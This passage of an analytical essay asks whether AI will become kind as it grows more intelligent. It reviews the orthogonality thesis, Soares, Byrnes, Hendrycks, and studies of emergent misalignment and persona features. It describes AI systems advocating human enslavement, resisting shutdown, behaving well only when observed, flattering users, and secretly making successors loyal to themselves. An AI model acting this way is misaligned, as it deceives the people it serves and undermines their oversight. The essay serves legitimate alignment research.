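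The objection that Sumner extrapolates from a single species also counts against premise 2. Only one living lineage has human-level intelligence, so comparisons between species can't easily separate the effect of living among allies from that of language, long childhoods or anything else peculiar to humans. We should therefore be less confident both in Sumner's extrapolation and in his critics' explanations of why humans turned out as they did.

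### Does the argument need the orthogonality thesis?

Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis, his claim that nearly any level of intelligence could go with nearly any final goal. A very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

He finds some support in David Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate action without a desire, though the thesis doesn't depend on it. He also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his pleasures and pains except those that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain the day before. This may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning how to get what he wants.

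The thesis is about which agents are possible, and Bostrom says explicitly that it does not rule out predicting what particular agents will do. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a weaker version, in which training a very intelligent system does not guarantee it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. Neither version describes what training usually produces.

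The common-cause argument is about evidence, so it doesn't depend on whether the thesis is true. Suppose a superintelligence that cares only about paperclips is possible, as the thesis says. Intelligence might still make the AI systems that people actually build kinder, if training gave them some concern for others that reasoning could work on. The human pattern would then be relevant to those systems.

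Heylighen thinks the thesis does not apply to language models, partly because of the frame problem. Any real decision involves far more possible actions and consequences than a computer could check, so an intelligent agent needs values to pick out what is relevant. But this shows at most that the agent needs some values, which don't have to be kind. For example, a burglar's values direct his attention to unlocked windows rather than the flowers in the garden.

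The thesis would also be false if intelligence far above the human level guaranteed kindness in any mind. Even then, the correlation among humans would be weak evidence that a superintelligent AI would be kind, because no human has ever been that intelligent.

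## How does training differ from the selection that shaped humans?

Premise 4 is that the process that produces AI supplies neither the cause that made people kind nor a substitute for it. Training differs from ancestral life in almost every respect that could have favoured kindness. Researchers disagree about whether training could still produce kindness in another way, and about whether competition between AI companies will act as a new kind of natural selection and favour selfishness.

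### The two processes compared

| | Human ancestors | A language model in training |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes, which build a brain that then learns | The network's parameters |
| What counts as success | Surviving offspring and relatives | Accurate predictions, approved answers or solved problems |
| Who gains from help | The recipient, and often the helper's own genes | The user and the developer |
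| Do partners meet again? | Often, for years | Seldom, since most training tasks stand alone |
| What if a partner comes to harm? | The helper may go hungry | The reward stays the same unless a judge or program notices the harm |
| Limits on thinking | Slow neurons and scarce energy | Computing power, which developers can add |

Selection shaped people's values indirectly. A brain has far too many connections for genes to set each one, so genes build a brain that learns. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a learning system, which starts out rather like an untrained neural network, and a mostly hardwired steering system, which sets the goals and rewards that shape the learning. In AI training, gradient descent changes a network's parameters directly, and the rewards come from a judge or program outside the network. These rewards normally stop when training stops, whereas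 a person's steering system keeps rewarding and punishing them throughout life.

Gradient descent is also more precise than natural selection. Selection acts on a mutation only through how many young its carriers leave, which also depends on luck. An accident can kill a kind animal as easily as an unkind one. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to its own effect on the loss. This precision could help developers who want a kind model, as long as they can tell kind answers from answers that only look kind.

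Neither process reliably produces an agent that wants what the process rewards. A commenter on the online essay *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* points out that a man could father hundreds of children by donating sperm, yet hardly any men try. Selection rewarded having offspring but left people wanting sex, love and family. The essay itself is more optimistic, because people still adopt children and pay for malaria nets in distant countries even though their intelligence gives them many ways to be selfish. A developer who rewards kind answers can't be sure of getting either result.

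Helping also rewards humans and models differently. A woman who fed her hunting partner kept that partner, and her children ate better as a result. When a model helps someone plan a budget, the developer may keep a customer and training may make similar answers more likely, but the person won't later help the model in return. If the budget ruins that person a month later, the reward the model received doesn't change.

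Limited brainpower may be another reason people have kind feelings. Someone tempted to steal food could try to work out who might see her, whom they would tell, and who would then refuse to hunt with her. Guilt usually leads her to a good enough decision faster. A mind that could do the calculation easily and accurately might steal whenever the risk was low. Mosleh and Rand's model is consistent with this, since deliberation can only make its intuitive cooperators less cooperative. However, nobody has measured how much of human kindness comes from limited brainpower. Language models have limited capacity too, and a general habit of helping may be simpler to learn than a separate calculation for every user.

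### Soares's four propositions

Soares (2022) argues in *Niceness is unnatural* that even if developers managed to put an AI under pressures like those of ancestral life, it would probably not become kind in any sense people would recognise.

He is answering a hopeful view that he pieces together from several people, including advocates of shard theory. This theory holds that a person's values consist of many separate drives, each formed when experience rewarded some behaviour in some kind of situation, and that an AI could acquire values in a similar way. On the hopeful view, a young mind that lives among other agents and is rewarded for treating them well will commonly come to care about what they want. Humans are the main evidence. Sociopaths haven't taken over the population, because people can often detect someone who wants a deal but doesn't care about them. An AI raised this way might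 not share human tastes in art or jokes, but it might respect other beings enough to cooperate with them.

Soares first proposes that kindness was only one way of gaining allies. An agent can also win trust without adopting anyone else's values, by building a record of honesty, making its thinking easy for others to read, or merging completely with a potential ally. A bank, for example, lends to people with good credit records without assuming that they care about the bank.

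Soares's second proposition is that the many details of human kindness depend on our ancestors' environment and the kind of brain they had. Two agents that both care about others may differ in how far they adopt others' goals, how patient they are, and what sorts of cheating they notice. If enough of these details change, the result may no longer look like kindness. He adds that power corrupts people, and that some other condition might corrupt an AI. For example, an AI might be generous to everyone until it met a person who asked for the same thing twice. Its developers wouldn't have tested for this, because no human behaves that way.

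The third proposition concerns empathy, which may depend on people using their own minds to model other people's. An AI might have nothing that corresponds closely to pain, and several different parts might perform the functions that pain performs in people. Its model of a suffering human would then have little in common with its model of itself, so it could predict the suffering without being moved by it. Soares offers this as an example of how minds built differently can respond differently to the same incentives.

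Finally, Soares proposes that kindness might not survive reflection. An AI that examines itself will find conflicts among its goals, and small differences in how it resolves them could have large effects. Suppose it notices that it is kind to a person smiling into its camera but indifferent to people it can't see. A human might decide to care about the distant people too, but the AI might decide that its kindness to the visible person was a mistake. He compares this to a man who enjoys sneering at his opponents but has a slight doubt about it. If the man thinks for long enough, he may side with the doubt, even though the pleasure was always stronger.

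Soares calls his specific examples implausible and uses them only to illustrate how many things could go differently. This makes the essay hard to refute but also limits what it establishes. An AI could win trust without kindness, but we can't infer from this how often training would lead to that solution. Like the counting arguments for pessimism, the argument about details is weakened by leaving out how training selects among the possibilities. The point about empathy is more specific, and researchers could investigate it by looking at how a model represents itself and other agents.

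### Does niceness have a basin of attraction?

Values could have basins of attraction, which are ranges of starting points that lead to the same end, much as rain falling anywhere in a valley runs down to the same lake. If kindness has a wide basin, developers need only get a model's values roughly right, and further learning and reflection will bring those values closer to kindness. If the basin is narrow, a small early error will lead to quite different values.

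A commenter on Soares's essay who had reviewed most of the posts on shard theory agreed with him that kindness won't appear by default, but thought training might still converge on it from some range of starting points. The commenter argued that if empathy depends on using the same circuits to model oneself and others, developers have learned something about what to build. They may even get these shared circuits without trying, because machine learning tends to find easy shortcuts and reusing circuits is one of them.

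The commenter also doubted that reflection would destroy kindness in an agent that already valued it and endorsed that value. Such an agent would avoid changes it expected to make it less kind, as a man who loves his brother would avoid joining a club he expected to turn them against each other. The danger would come earlier, when the agent had some kind impulses but had not yet endorsed them. The commenter accepted that getting an AI safely through this period would be difficult.

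Kindness appears often in nature, so another commenter argued that it can hardly be unnatural and suggested "Niceness is contingent" as a better title. Tamarins, for example, deliver food to their families. But tamarins are products of natural selection, as we are, so their behavior is evidence that selection often leads to helping and is little evidence about gradient descent.

Another commenter asked for an argument that small differences in a mind have such large effects. Much of the dispute depends on how large these effects are, which neither side has measured. Soares supports his view with analogies and imagined cases, and the more hopeful commenters do much the same.

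### Evolution's reasons and the brain's methods

Evolutionary accounts explain the function of kindness but not the mechanism that produces it in a living person. AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner argue, in the discussion of *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment*, that only the mechanism matters for building AI.

Pope points out that selection affected human values only indirectly, by shaping how people learn values from experience. Turner adds that once we know what the genome is and what brains it tends to grow, we learn nothing more from evolutionary history about how those brains will behave. Pope compares AI developers to the Wright brothers, who studied birds in order to fly but did not have to repeat their evolution.

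This is a serious challenge to premise 4. Developers might be able to copy a human way of learning instead of recreating the conditions of ancestral life, such as famine and group hunting. But they would first have to find out how that way of learning works.

Some participants in the discussion doubted that the distinction helps. One cited the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who explains the spread of cooperation through genes and through learning in much the same way. Relatives tend to live near one another, and people copy neighbours who do well. Both processes put cooperators near each other, where they benefit from each other's help. A powerful AI wouldn't grow up among people as one of them, and would have little reason to expect its choices to match theirs. If Skyrms is right, copying the human way of learning may not be enough to make an AI cooperative without something like human company.

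Another participant objects that people are kind mainly to each other. Few are vegan, and an AI that learned human kindness perfectly might treat us as we treat ants. One reply estimates how much more kindness an AI would need. If only one person in n is kind enough to trust with power over weaker creatures, then finding that person takes

log₂ n

yes-or-no choices, each of which halves the number of candidates. For one person in 1,000 this is about 10 choices, and for one in a billion it is about 30. The reply takes such small numbers to mean that ordinary human learning comes close to producing the kindness we want from AI.

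The calculation assumes that someone can recognise the kindest candidate, which is difficult if the candidates know what the judges are looking for. It also starts from human brains. A language model learns differently, and we can't use the calculation to estimate how many changes it would need to become as kind as an average person.

### Byrnes's social drives

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, proposes that the brain's steering system, located in the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate social drives. These drives lead to compassion, friendship and a sense of justice, as well as spite.

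Two of these drives matter most here. In an earlier version from 2024, one makes us want another person to feel pleasure, and the other makes us want that person to feel pleasure when thinking about us. Byrnes now calls the rewards behind them Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he estimates that Approval Reward probably affects most people thousands of times a day. It works even when they are alone, because they imagine what their friends and heroes would think, so they take pride in following norms that nobody is there to enforce. If Byrnes is right, a desire for approval can develop into something close to a cooperative disposition.

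Byrnes thinks developers wouldn't get the same result by rewarding an AI whenever it behaves well. If a programmer secretly pressed a reward button each time she noticed her robot following the rules, he expects that the robot would learn to want her to notice it following them. It would then have no reason to follow them when it could break them unnoticed.

He thinks Approval Reward works differently because it responds to a person's thoughts as well as her actions. A boy who plans to cheat at cards can feel ashamed before he touches the deck. The programmer can't see the robot's plans and can punish only the cheating she detects. Feedback training resembles the button more than the boy's shame, since judges mostly assess a model's answers and can't directly check why it gave them.

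Approval Reward also replaces some of the difficult calculation involved in planning far ahead. An 18-year-old who wants to be a doctor takes a chemistry class, though she won't qualify for many years and has never experienced the rewards of the job. Byrnes thinks she does it largely because she feels proud of her plan today. An AI that could plan far ahead without that kind of encouragement would have less need for people's approval.

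On this account, people's intelligence depends mainly on the learning system and their kindness on drives in the steering system, so a developer could build a powerful learner without those drives. This fits the evidence that intelligence does little to prevent psychopathy, and Byrnes allows that some sociopaths may lack Approval Reward.

Byrnes thinks that whether future AI has anything like Approval Reward depends on how people build the AI. Language models already show some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces, because they learned to imitate people who have it. Pessimists expect this behaviour to break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes doesn't take a side, since he doubts that language models will lead to human-level AI. An AI that learned mainly through reinforcement would have no Approval Reward unless programmers wrote it into the code, and so far nobody knows how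 to do that. He thinks that agents that simply maximise some fixed measure of how good the world is could not have Approval Reward in any form that would produce the effects it has in humans.

### Could developers build the drives in?

Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) considers what would happen if programmers did work out the code. He warns against copying people exactly. An AI wouldn't have a human body or childhood, so the same drives could have different effects. He would also leave out the drives that make people enjoy their enemies' suffering and pick fights with them.

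Even the more prosocial drives could cause problems. An AI with only Sympathy Reward would want people to feel pleasure, so it might put everyone on a heroin drip. Byrnes hopes Approval Reward would restrain it by making it take pride in respecting what people want. The AI might also sympathize with the wrong things, ignoring humans as people ignore bacteria or spending its resources looking after teddy bears.

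Byrnes was long undecided about whether these drives would survive a great difference in power, and he presents the problem as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist notes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught. A superintelligence could invent lies that nobody would ever detect, so it would have no reason to picture this. The optimist replies that people also want to live up to the standards of fictional characters, such as a cartoon hero, whom they can't fool or bribe. The pessimist answers that people with unchecked power, or no social contact, often do start behaving badly.

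If the pessimistic view is right, much of what looks like a cooperative disposition in people is closer to strategic cooperation, and depends on at least a small chance that cheating will be discovered. Cooperation in anonymous games doesn't rule this out, because the players grew up in a world where cheaters often get caught.

Byrnes's proposal that small groups of cells in the hypothalamus control the social drives is still a hypothesis, and much of his case rests on how well it explains everyday behaviour. A commenter on his *Social drives 2* (2025) objected that a desire for approval can sustain a norm but can't start one, because nobody wins approval for enforcing a rule that others don't yet care about. Byrnes replied with a two-step account, in which social patterns first arise for reasons unrelated to approval. This seems plausible, but it means Approval Reward alone doesn't determine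 which norms an agent learns to be proud of.

### Will competition select for selfish AI?

Byrnes wants developers to choose an AI's drives carefully, but Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubts they will have much choice. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that competition between companies and between armies will select among AI systems much as natural selection does among animals.

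Natural selection doesn't require genes, and AI meets the three conditions for it that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out. Companies build different systems, base new ones on old ones, and abandon those that do badly. Hendrycks expects the systems that survive to be selfish, meaning they behave in ways that help them spread at others' expense, whatever their intentions. Suppose one firm tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its AI only not to get caught breaking it. The rival's AI has more options and may earn more money, which would lead other firms to copy it.

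Hendrycks argues that the processes that made people kind would not make AIs kind to us. Returning favours makes sense for an AI only while people have something to offer. Kin selection would favour kindness to other AIs rather than to humans, who are not their kin. Groups of AIs that excluded humans would do better than mixed groups once humans could no longer contribute. If he is right, AIs might evolve real kindness towards their allies, as our ancestors may have done, but humans would not be among those allies.

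In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich reply that Dan Hendrycks uses two meanings of natural selection. The broad meaning, based on Lewontin's conditions of variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success, covers dog breeding as well as evolution in the wild. The narrow meaning covers only blind selection, in which nobody chooses the survivors for a purpose. Boudry and Friederich think that only blind selection tends to produce selfishness. Breeders, by contrast, have made many dogs meek and obedient by refusing to breed from those that attack people. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By this standard, AI systems were still domesticated when the paper was written, since people decided which models to develop and release.

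Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army may want lethal AI. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI could become dangerous if it "went feral" by copying itself without human supervision and competing for money and computing power. They think AI systems that planned their own improvements would not be evolving blindly either, though this is little comfort if the systems' plans are bad for us.

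In *The Selfish Machine*, a summary of the paper with the same title, Boudry (2025) adds that thousands of years of breeding have not completely removed wolf traits from dogs. Dogs still bite, and farm animals still struggle when they face slaughter. An AI has no wild ancestry to overcome. But wild ancestry also helped the first people to breed dogs. Wolves live in packs and care for their young, so these breeders started with an animal that was already social. AI developers don't start with anything similar, unless human writing supplies it.

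Hendrycks's strongest point is that developers can select only for what they can observe. He compares AI to the Volkswagen cars whose software reduced emissions during official tests but not on the road. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it was already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This seems right about deliberate schemes, but a model can also behave badly without scheming. If customers prefer an assistant that calls their business plans brilliant, companies will copy that assistant, and flattery will spread even though nobody wanted customers to lose their savings on bad plans.

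Competition doesn't always make products more dangerous. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, helped by regulation and by the cost of accidents. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed poor security and contributed to the company's bankruptcy. They accept that AI will be harder to regulate, because it has many uses and engineers understand little of how it works. But they note that plant breeders also worked for centuries without understanding genetics, though some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous. Another difference between planes and AI favours Hendrycks, because a plane crash is obvious, while someone who follows an assistant's bad advice may never find out that it was bad.

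Boudry and Friederich set aside a different argument for expecting AI to protect itself. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent stays switched on. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can’t fetch coffee if you’re dead." An AI could therefore resist shutdown even if natural selection had not shaped it.

### What could evidence settle?

Some of the dispute over natural selection is about words, such as whether dog breeding counts as natural selection, and makes no practical difference. The empirical question is what buyers, regulators and companies reward. Researchers could test for harmful behaviour that customers rarely notice, such as subtle flattery, and see whether models that show more of it gain or lose users. They could also track how many decisions about the next generation of models people still make themselves. If people hand over more of those decisions,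 the comparison with domestic animals will weaken.

Pope and Turner could be right about what developers should study even if the evolutionary explanation of kindness is also right. Whether a learner without human drives can become kind through experience is still an open question. Byrnes's view suggests an experiment in which researchers reward one group of artificial agents only for what they do and another partly for what they plan, then see which agents keep helping when nothing records their behaviour. Nobody yet knows how to build a faithful version of Approval Reward, but even a crude one would provide some evidence.

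Researchers could also test how wide the basin is by training many models with slightly different data and designs, rewarding them all for kindness, and comparing how they behave in situations that training didn't cover. They could then ask each model to revise its own principles several times. If the models became more alike, that would support the commenters who think kindness has a basin, and if they drifted apart, it would support Soares. But Soares is mainly concerned about systems far more capable than any researchers can test safely, and those systems might reflect on their values in ways today's models can't.

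## Does learning from human writing copy the link?

A language model could acquire the human link between intelligence and kindness from human writing, without the history that produced it in people. Models learn which traits go together in people and fictional characters, and training that changes one trait often changes others. But no published study seems to have tested whether the more intelligent characters a model plays are also kinder.

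### How training selects a persona

According to Marks and colleagues, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and it predicts them better if it learns which traits go together. For example, a woman who has patiently explained a tax rule to three strangers will probably be polite to a fourth.

Researchers can find such patterns in a model's internal activity. *PERSONA* (2026) represents each trait as a direction in that activity and reports that the directions for "nervous" and "careless" are similar. It attributes the similarity to text in which anxious people are distracted or clumsy.

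Developers can get a basic assistant from a pretrained model without further training. They give it the start of a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant and let it predict the next reply. In 2021, for instance, researchers placed fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. After such an opening, the most probable reply is one that a helpful character would write.

Feedback training refines this character. Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is, and ask what sort of character would give that answer. In an idealised form, the probability of each character changes according to

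P(character | answer) ∝ P(answer | character) × P(character),

where P(character) is its probability before the example and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the training examples show the Assistant slipping security flaws into code that users want to rely on. The table uses invented numbers.

| Character | Probability at first | Chance of adding a flaw | After one example | After two examples |
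|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and well-meaning | 90% | 1% | 31% | 1% |
| Careless | 8% | 10% | 28% | 10% |
| Malicious | 2% | 60% | 41% | 89% |

The malicious character is the rarest at first, but it is the most likely to have added the flaws, so it soon dominates. Malicious characters also lie and threaten people, so the model's behaviour changes in conversations unrelated to code.

The result depends on what the user asked for. If a teacher requests flawed code for a lesson on security, all three characters would supply it, so their probabilities stay the same. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. They report that when the training examples include explicit requests for insecure code, the model does not become broadly misaligned, meaning harmful in general.

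Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to describe all training after pretraining this way. Trained models also have a few internal features that their pretrained versions lack, so they must have learned something new.

The same reasoning provides the strongest case that imitation copies the link. Suppose 60 per cent of the clever characters in human writing are kind, compared with 40 per cent of the others. If the model at first gives equal probability to a clever Assistant and an ordinary one, the chance that the Assistant is kind is 50 per cent. Training on correct answers might then make the model certain that the Assistant is clever, which would raise the chance to 60 per cent. Kindness would have increased with ability, although nobody rewarded kindness and the model never depended on allies. Further gains in ability would not raise the chance above 60 per cent unless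 the cleverest characters in the text are kinder still.

### Traits that move together

The best evidence that traits come in bundles is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned several models, or trained them further, on 6,000 requests for computer code with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards the models gave malicious answers to general questions, and one advocated enslaving humans.

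*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear when the code was secure, so training on code is not enough to cause it. It also did not appear when the examples presented the insecure code as educational. This last result fits the persona account well, because the code still had flaws but no longer suggested a bad character.

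*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and found that training on bad advice in eight other fields also caused it. One version was trained to give incorrect advice about car maintenance. When the researchers asked it for ten quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct advice in the same fields did not become misaligned.

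Other researchers have found the effect in smaller, openly available models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four such models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions between 17 and 35 per cent of the time, compared with at most 0.4 per cent after training on good advice. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned in medicine, finance and sport gave misaligned answers to questions on other subjects 27, 35 and 27 per cent of the time, respectively.

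These rates depend on the questions and on the AI models that grade the answers. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge criticism that the standard test is unrealistic and sensitive to such choices. However, the contrast between good and bad advice is large, and several teams have found it.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to a particular kind of text. Of the 2.1 million features, the one that controlled misalignment most strongly responds to quotes from morally questionable characters, and they call it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Training therefore seems to have selected a kind of character the model had already learned.

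The change is easy to reverse. After Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code, it gave almost no misaligned answers. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, although the original training had nothing to do with health. Training on good behaviour in one area, like training on bad behaviour, seems to affect behaviour in others.

### Does the bundle include intelligence?

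Emergent misalignment shows that harmful traits go together, but not that kindness goes with intelligence. One result from Wang and colleagues comes closer to showing this, because training models on wrong answers in mathematics and science caused about as much misalignment as training them on bad medical advice.

This could mean that the model associates being wrong with being unkind, or it may have learned to imitate an intelligent person who gives wrong answers to mislead a student. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, which fits deliberate sabotage better than stupidity, though part of the difference may come from how the researchers graded joking answers. They could separate the two explanations by training a model on honest mistakes, such as the answers of a student who shows his working, admits he is unsure and gets the sum wrong.

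Malice and factual error are also partly separate inside GPT-4o. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, while strengthening a feature related to sarcasm did lead to false statements. GPT-4o has apparently learned several kinds of bad character, not all of which make it less accurate.

### What people write about AI

If personas come from pretraining, changing the pretraining text should change them. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind misalignment. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination, and blog posts full of mockery. But fine-tuning models on these documents did not reliably make them misaligned, even after a program had turned the documents into questions and answers.

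Question-and-answer pairs that another AI wrote on the same themes had more effect. In one model, they led to misaligned answers up to 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent when the themes came from random documents. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach one of the model's existing personas to the assistant role, and that examples written as an assistant's answers do this efficiently. The search could not show that the villain stories created the features, because the researchers did not change the models' pretraining data.

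For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on text that differed only in what it contained about AI. They then described situations an AI assistant might face, such as designing its successor, and asked each model to choose between two actions for the assistant. One action was always misaligned but tempting, for example secretly making the successor loyal to the assistant's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

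| Pretraining text | Questions the added documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus 1% about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus 1% about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The added documents were synthetic and included news articles, research papers and science fiction. Adding examples of good behaviour helped far more than removing bad ones, and the added examples also helped on questions that none of the documents covered.

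The benefit remained after Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training in following instructions and refusing dangerous requests. With a prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary web text. However, after this further training, the model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

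The added documents lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by at most 4 percentage points. Models of roughly equal ability can therefore make very different choices, depending on the documents they were trained on. The imitation view predicts this, but it also means that kindness need not increase with ability. However, the models were small, and choosing between two written options is easier than behaving well when a task offers real opportunities to cheat.

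It is also unclear which characters an AI assistant will resemble. The human link appears in writing about humans, but one of the first things a model learns in feedback training is that the Assistant is an AI. Marks and colleagues point out that many fictional AIs are bad role models, such as HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Early in this training, assistants sometimes say they want to take over the world to make paperclips, a goal they probably got from writing about dangerous AI. Characters far more intelligent than any human are mostly imaginary, so a model learns about them from what authors fear or hope.

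### Does a cleverer persona act more kindly?

In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026), agreeable personas led to cooperation in all three GPT models tested. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), models generally sent different amounts of money in trust games when playing the role of a selfish person than when playing an unselfish one. The kinder personas acted that way because the researchers had described them as kind, so these experiments don't show whether describing a persona as intelligent has the same effect.

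Personas also don't always behave like the people they represent. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, Ma (2024) gave models various identities and had them play the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to share with another who has no say. Assigning a human identity did not make the models give as humans do, and the effects of different prompts followed no clear pattern across models.

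If models copy the human link, intelligence and kindness should also be correlated across the personas they play. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 generated 2,000 personas whose scores on standard personality traits were correlated in generally plausible ways. By contrast, *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 poorly approximated human questionnaire data when they played specific people, though neither result concerns intelligence.

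Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, come closest to testing whether learning from human writing copies the link. They gave each persona several personality traits, including agreeableness, and a level of cognitive reflection, the tendency to check an intuitive answer. In a typical test of this tendency, people have to give the volume of dirt in a hole that measures 3 feet in each direction. The tempting answer is 27 cubic feet, but a hole contains no dirt.

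The personas described their own personalities much as real people do, but most of them did unrealistically well on the test. Every persona that Claude Sonnet 4.6 played got full marks, including those meant to be unreflective. With three other models, 49 to 85 per cent of the personas got full marks, compared with under 10 per cent of the 473 adults who took the same test. The human links between reflection and everyday decisions carried over only in part. With Claude Sonnet 5, three of the ten links that Weatherhead and colleagues could assess were consistent with the human pattern, three were not, and four were unclear.

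*Artificial Impressions* (2025) also offers a small piece of evidence against a strong link. It measured the impressions that models form internally of the people who write to them, and found a weak negative correlation between warmth and competence. This may be because casual language seems friendly but unprofessional. A model's impressions of users may also differ from how it plays a character.

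### The missing experiment

A direct test could begin with several hundred short biographies that differ only in how intelligent the person is. The model would play the dictator game with $100 as each person. *Interpolative Decoding* (2025) gradually varies personality traits and measures how much the model gives. Researchers would vary intelligence the same way.

The test would need at least two checks. Some biographies should describe people as healthier or better looking, to show whether any flattering description makes a persona more generous. Each persona should also take a reasoning test, because a model may still reason very well while playing a supposedly dull character, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

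Researchers could then have the model invent characters, such as a plumber in Leeds or a retired judge, without mentioning intelligence or kindness. They would measure both traits in each character and calculate the correlation. They would need about 215 characters to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation as strong as the Swedish one between ability and giving (about 0.19) at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

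Both tests should use pretrained models as well as finished assistants. *PERSONA* found that models strongly resist efforts to make them self-interested, which it attributes to safety training. A finished assistant might therefore be generous whatever character it plays, which would hide any link the model learned from text.

### Clever villains

Human writing also describes many people who are intelligent and cruel. Professor Moriarty is as clever as Sherlock Holmes, and a model that predicts detective stories has to be able to write both. Vetter and colleagues found that the feature with the strongest effect in one Qwen model represented a "Machiavellian strategist". Strengthening it made 16 per cent of the model's answers misaligned. The model had evidently learned that cunning and ruthlessness can go together.

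Supporters of the imitation view can reply that a model can learn about a character without adopting it, just as a novelist can describe a murderer without becoming one. Feedback training rewards helpful answers, which Moriarty would rarely give, so it should make the model less likely to act like him.

This works for villains who behave badly during training. But suppose a con man spends years being helpful to a rich widow before he steals her savings. In training he would give the same answers as a kind man, so P(answer | character) is the same for both, and no number of examples changes their relative probabilities. The result then depends on how common each character was in the text. Supporters can answer that honest helpers are far more common than patient con men, and that most con men occasionally give answers a kind man wouldn't. The experiment by Tice and colleagues suggests that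 developers can also make the good character more common before feedback training begins.

### What people praise and what they do

Writing may also record people's ideals better than their behaviour. A eulogy might mention a man's gifts to the local hospital but not that he never tipped waiters. Writers may also exaggerate the link if they expect cleverer people to be kinder, as Myers and Everett's participants did. A model could then learn a stronger link than the one that exists among people.

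Models seem kinder than people in some experiments. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56 per cent of rounds with a fixed partner but 29 per cent when their partners changed. Most models cooperated more than people in both conditions. Human writing may not be the reason, since *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) notes that training after pretraining can move a model's behaviour away from human behaviour.

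Defenders of the imitation view can reasonably reply that people would benefit more from an AI that copied their ideals than from one that copied their behaviour. Human writing also includes court records, diaries and complaints about neighbours, so models learn about bad behaviour too. But people benefit only if the ideals affect what a model does. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) strengthened traits such as altruism inside a model and found that the model's rhetoric and its strategy in games could diverge. Weatherhead and colleagues similarly found that models copied how people described themselves better than how they performed.

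### Is portraying kindness the same as having it?

A model might produce the words of a kind person without being moved by anyone's suffering, just as an actor can weep at a patient's bedside on stage and feel nothing afterward.

One reply is that a model's performance has real effects. A model playing a careful programmer writes code that works, whereas an actor playing a surgeon can't operate. If a model playing a kind adviser talks someone out of a ruinous loan, that person keeps their money whether or not the model felt anything. The practical question is whether the performance lasts, as a cooperative disposition would.

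That depends on whether anything besides the character controls the model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme, the model is an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off, so a kind Assistant is little evidence of what the whole system will do. At the other, the model has no goals and runs the Assistant as a simulation, much as an operating system runs a program, so a kind character is enough for the system to behave kindly.

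In between, the system might have a simple mechanism for choosing among characters. If developers trained a model to keep people talking, it might play a sympathetic friend to a lonely man and an admirer to a vain one, because those characters hold their attention. Neither character would be trying to manipulate anyone, but the system as a whole would be exploiting both men.

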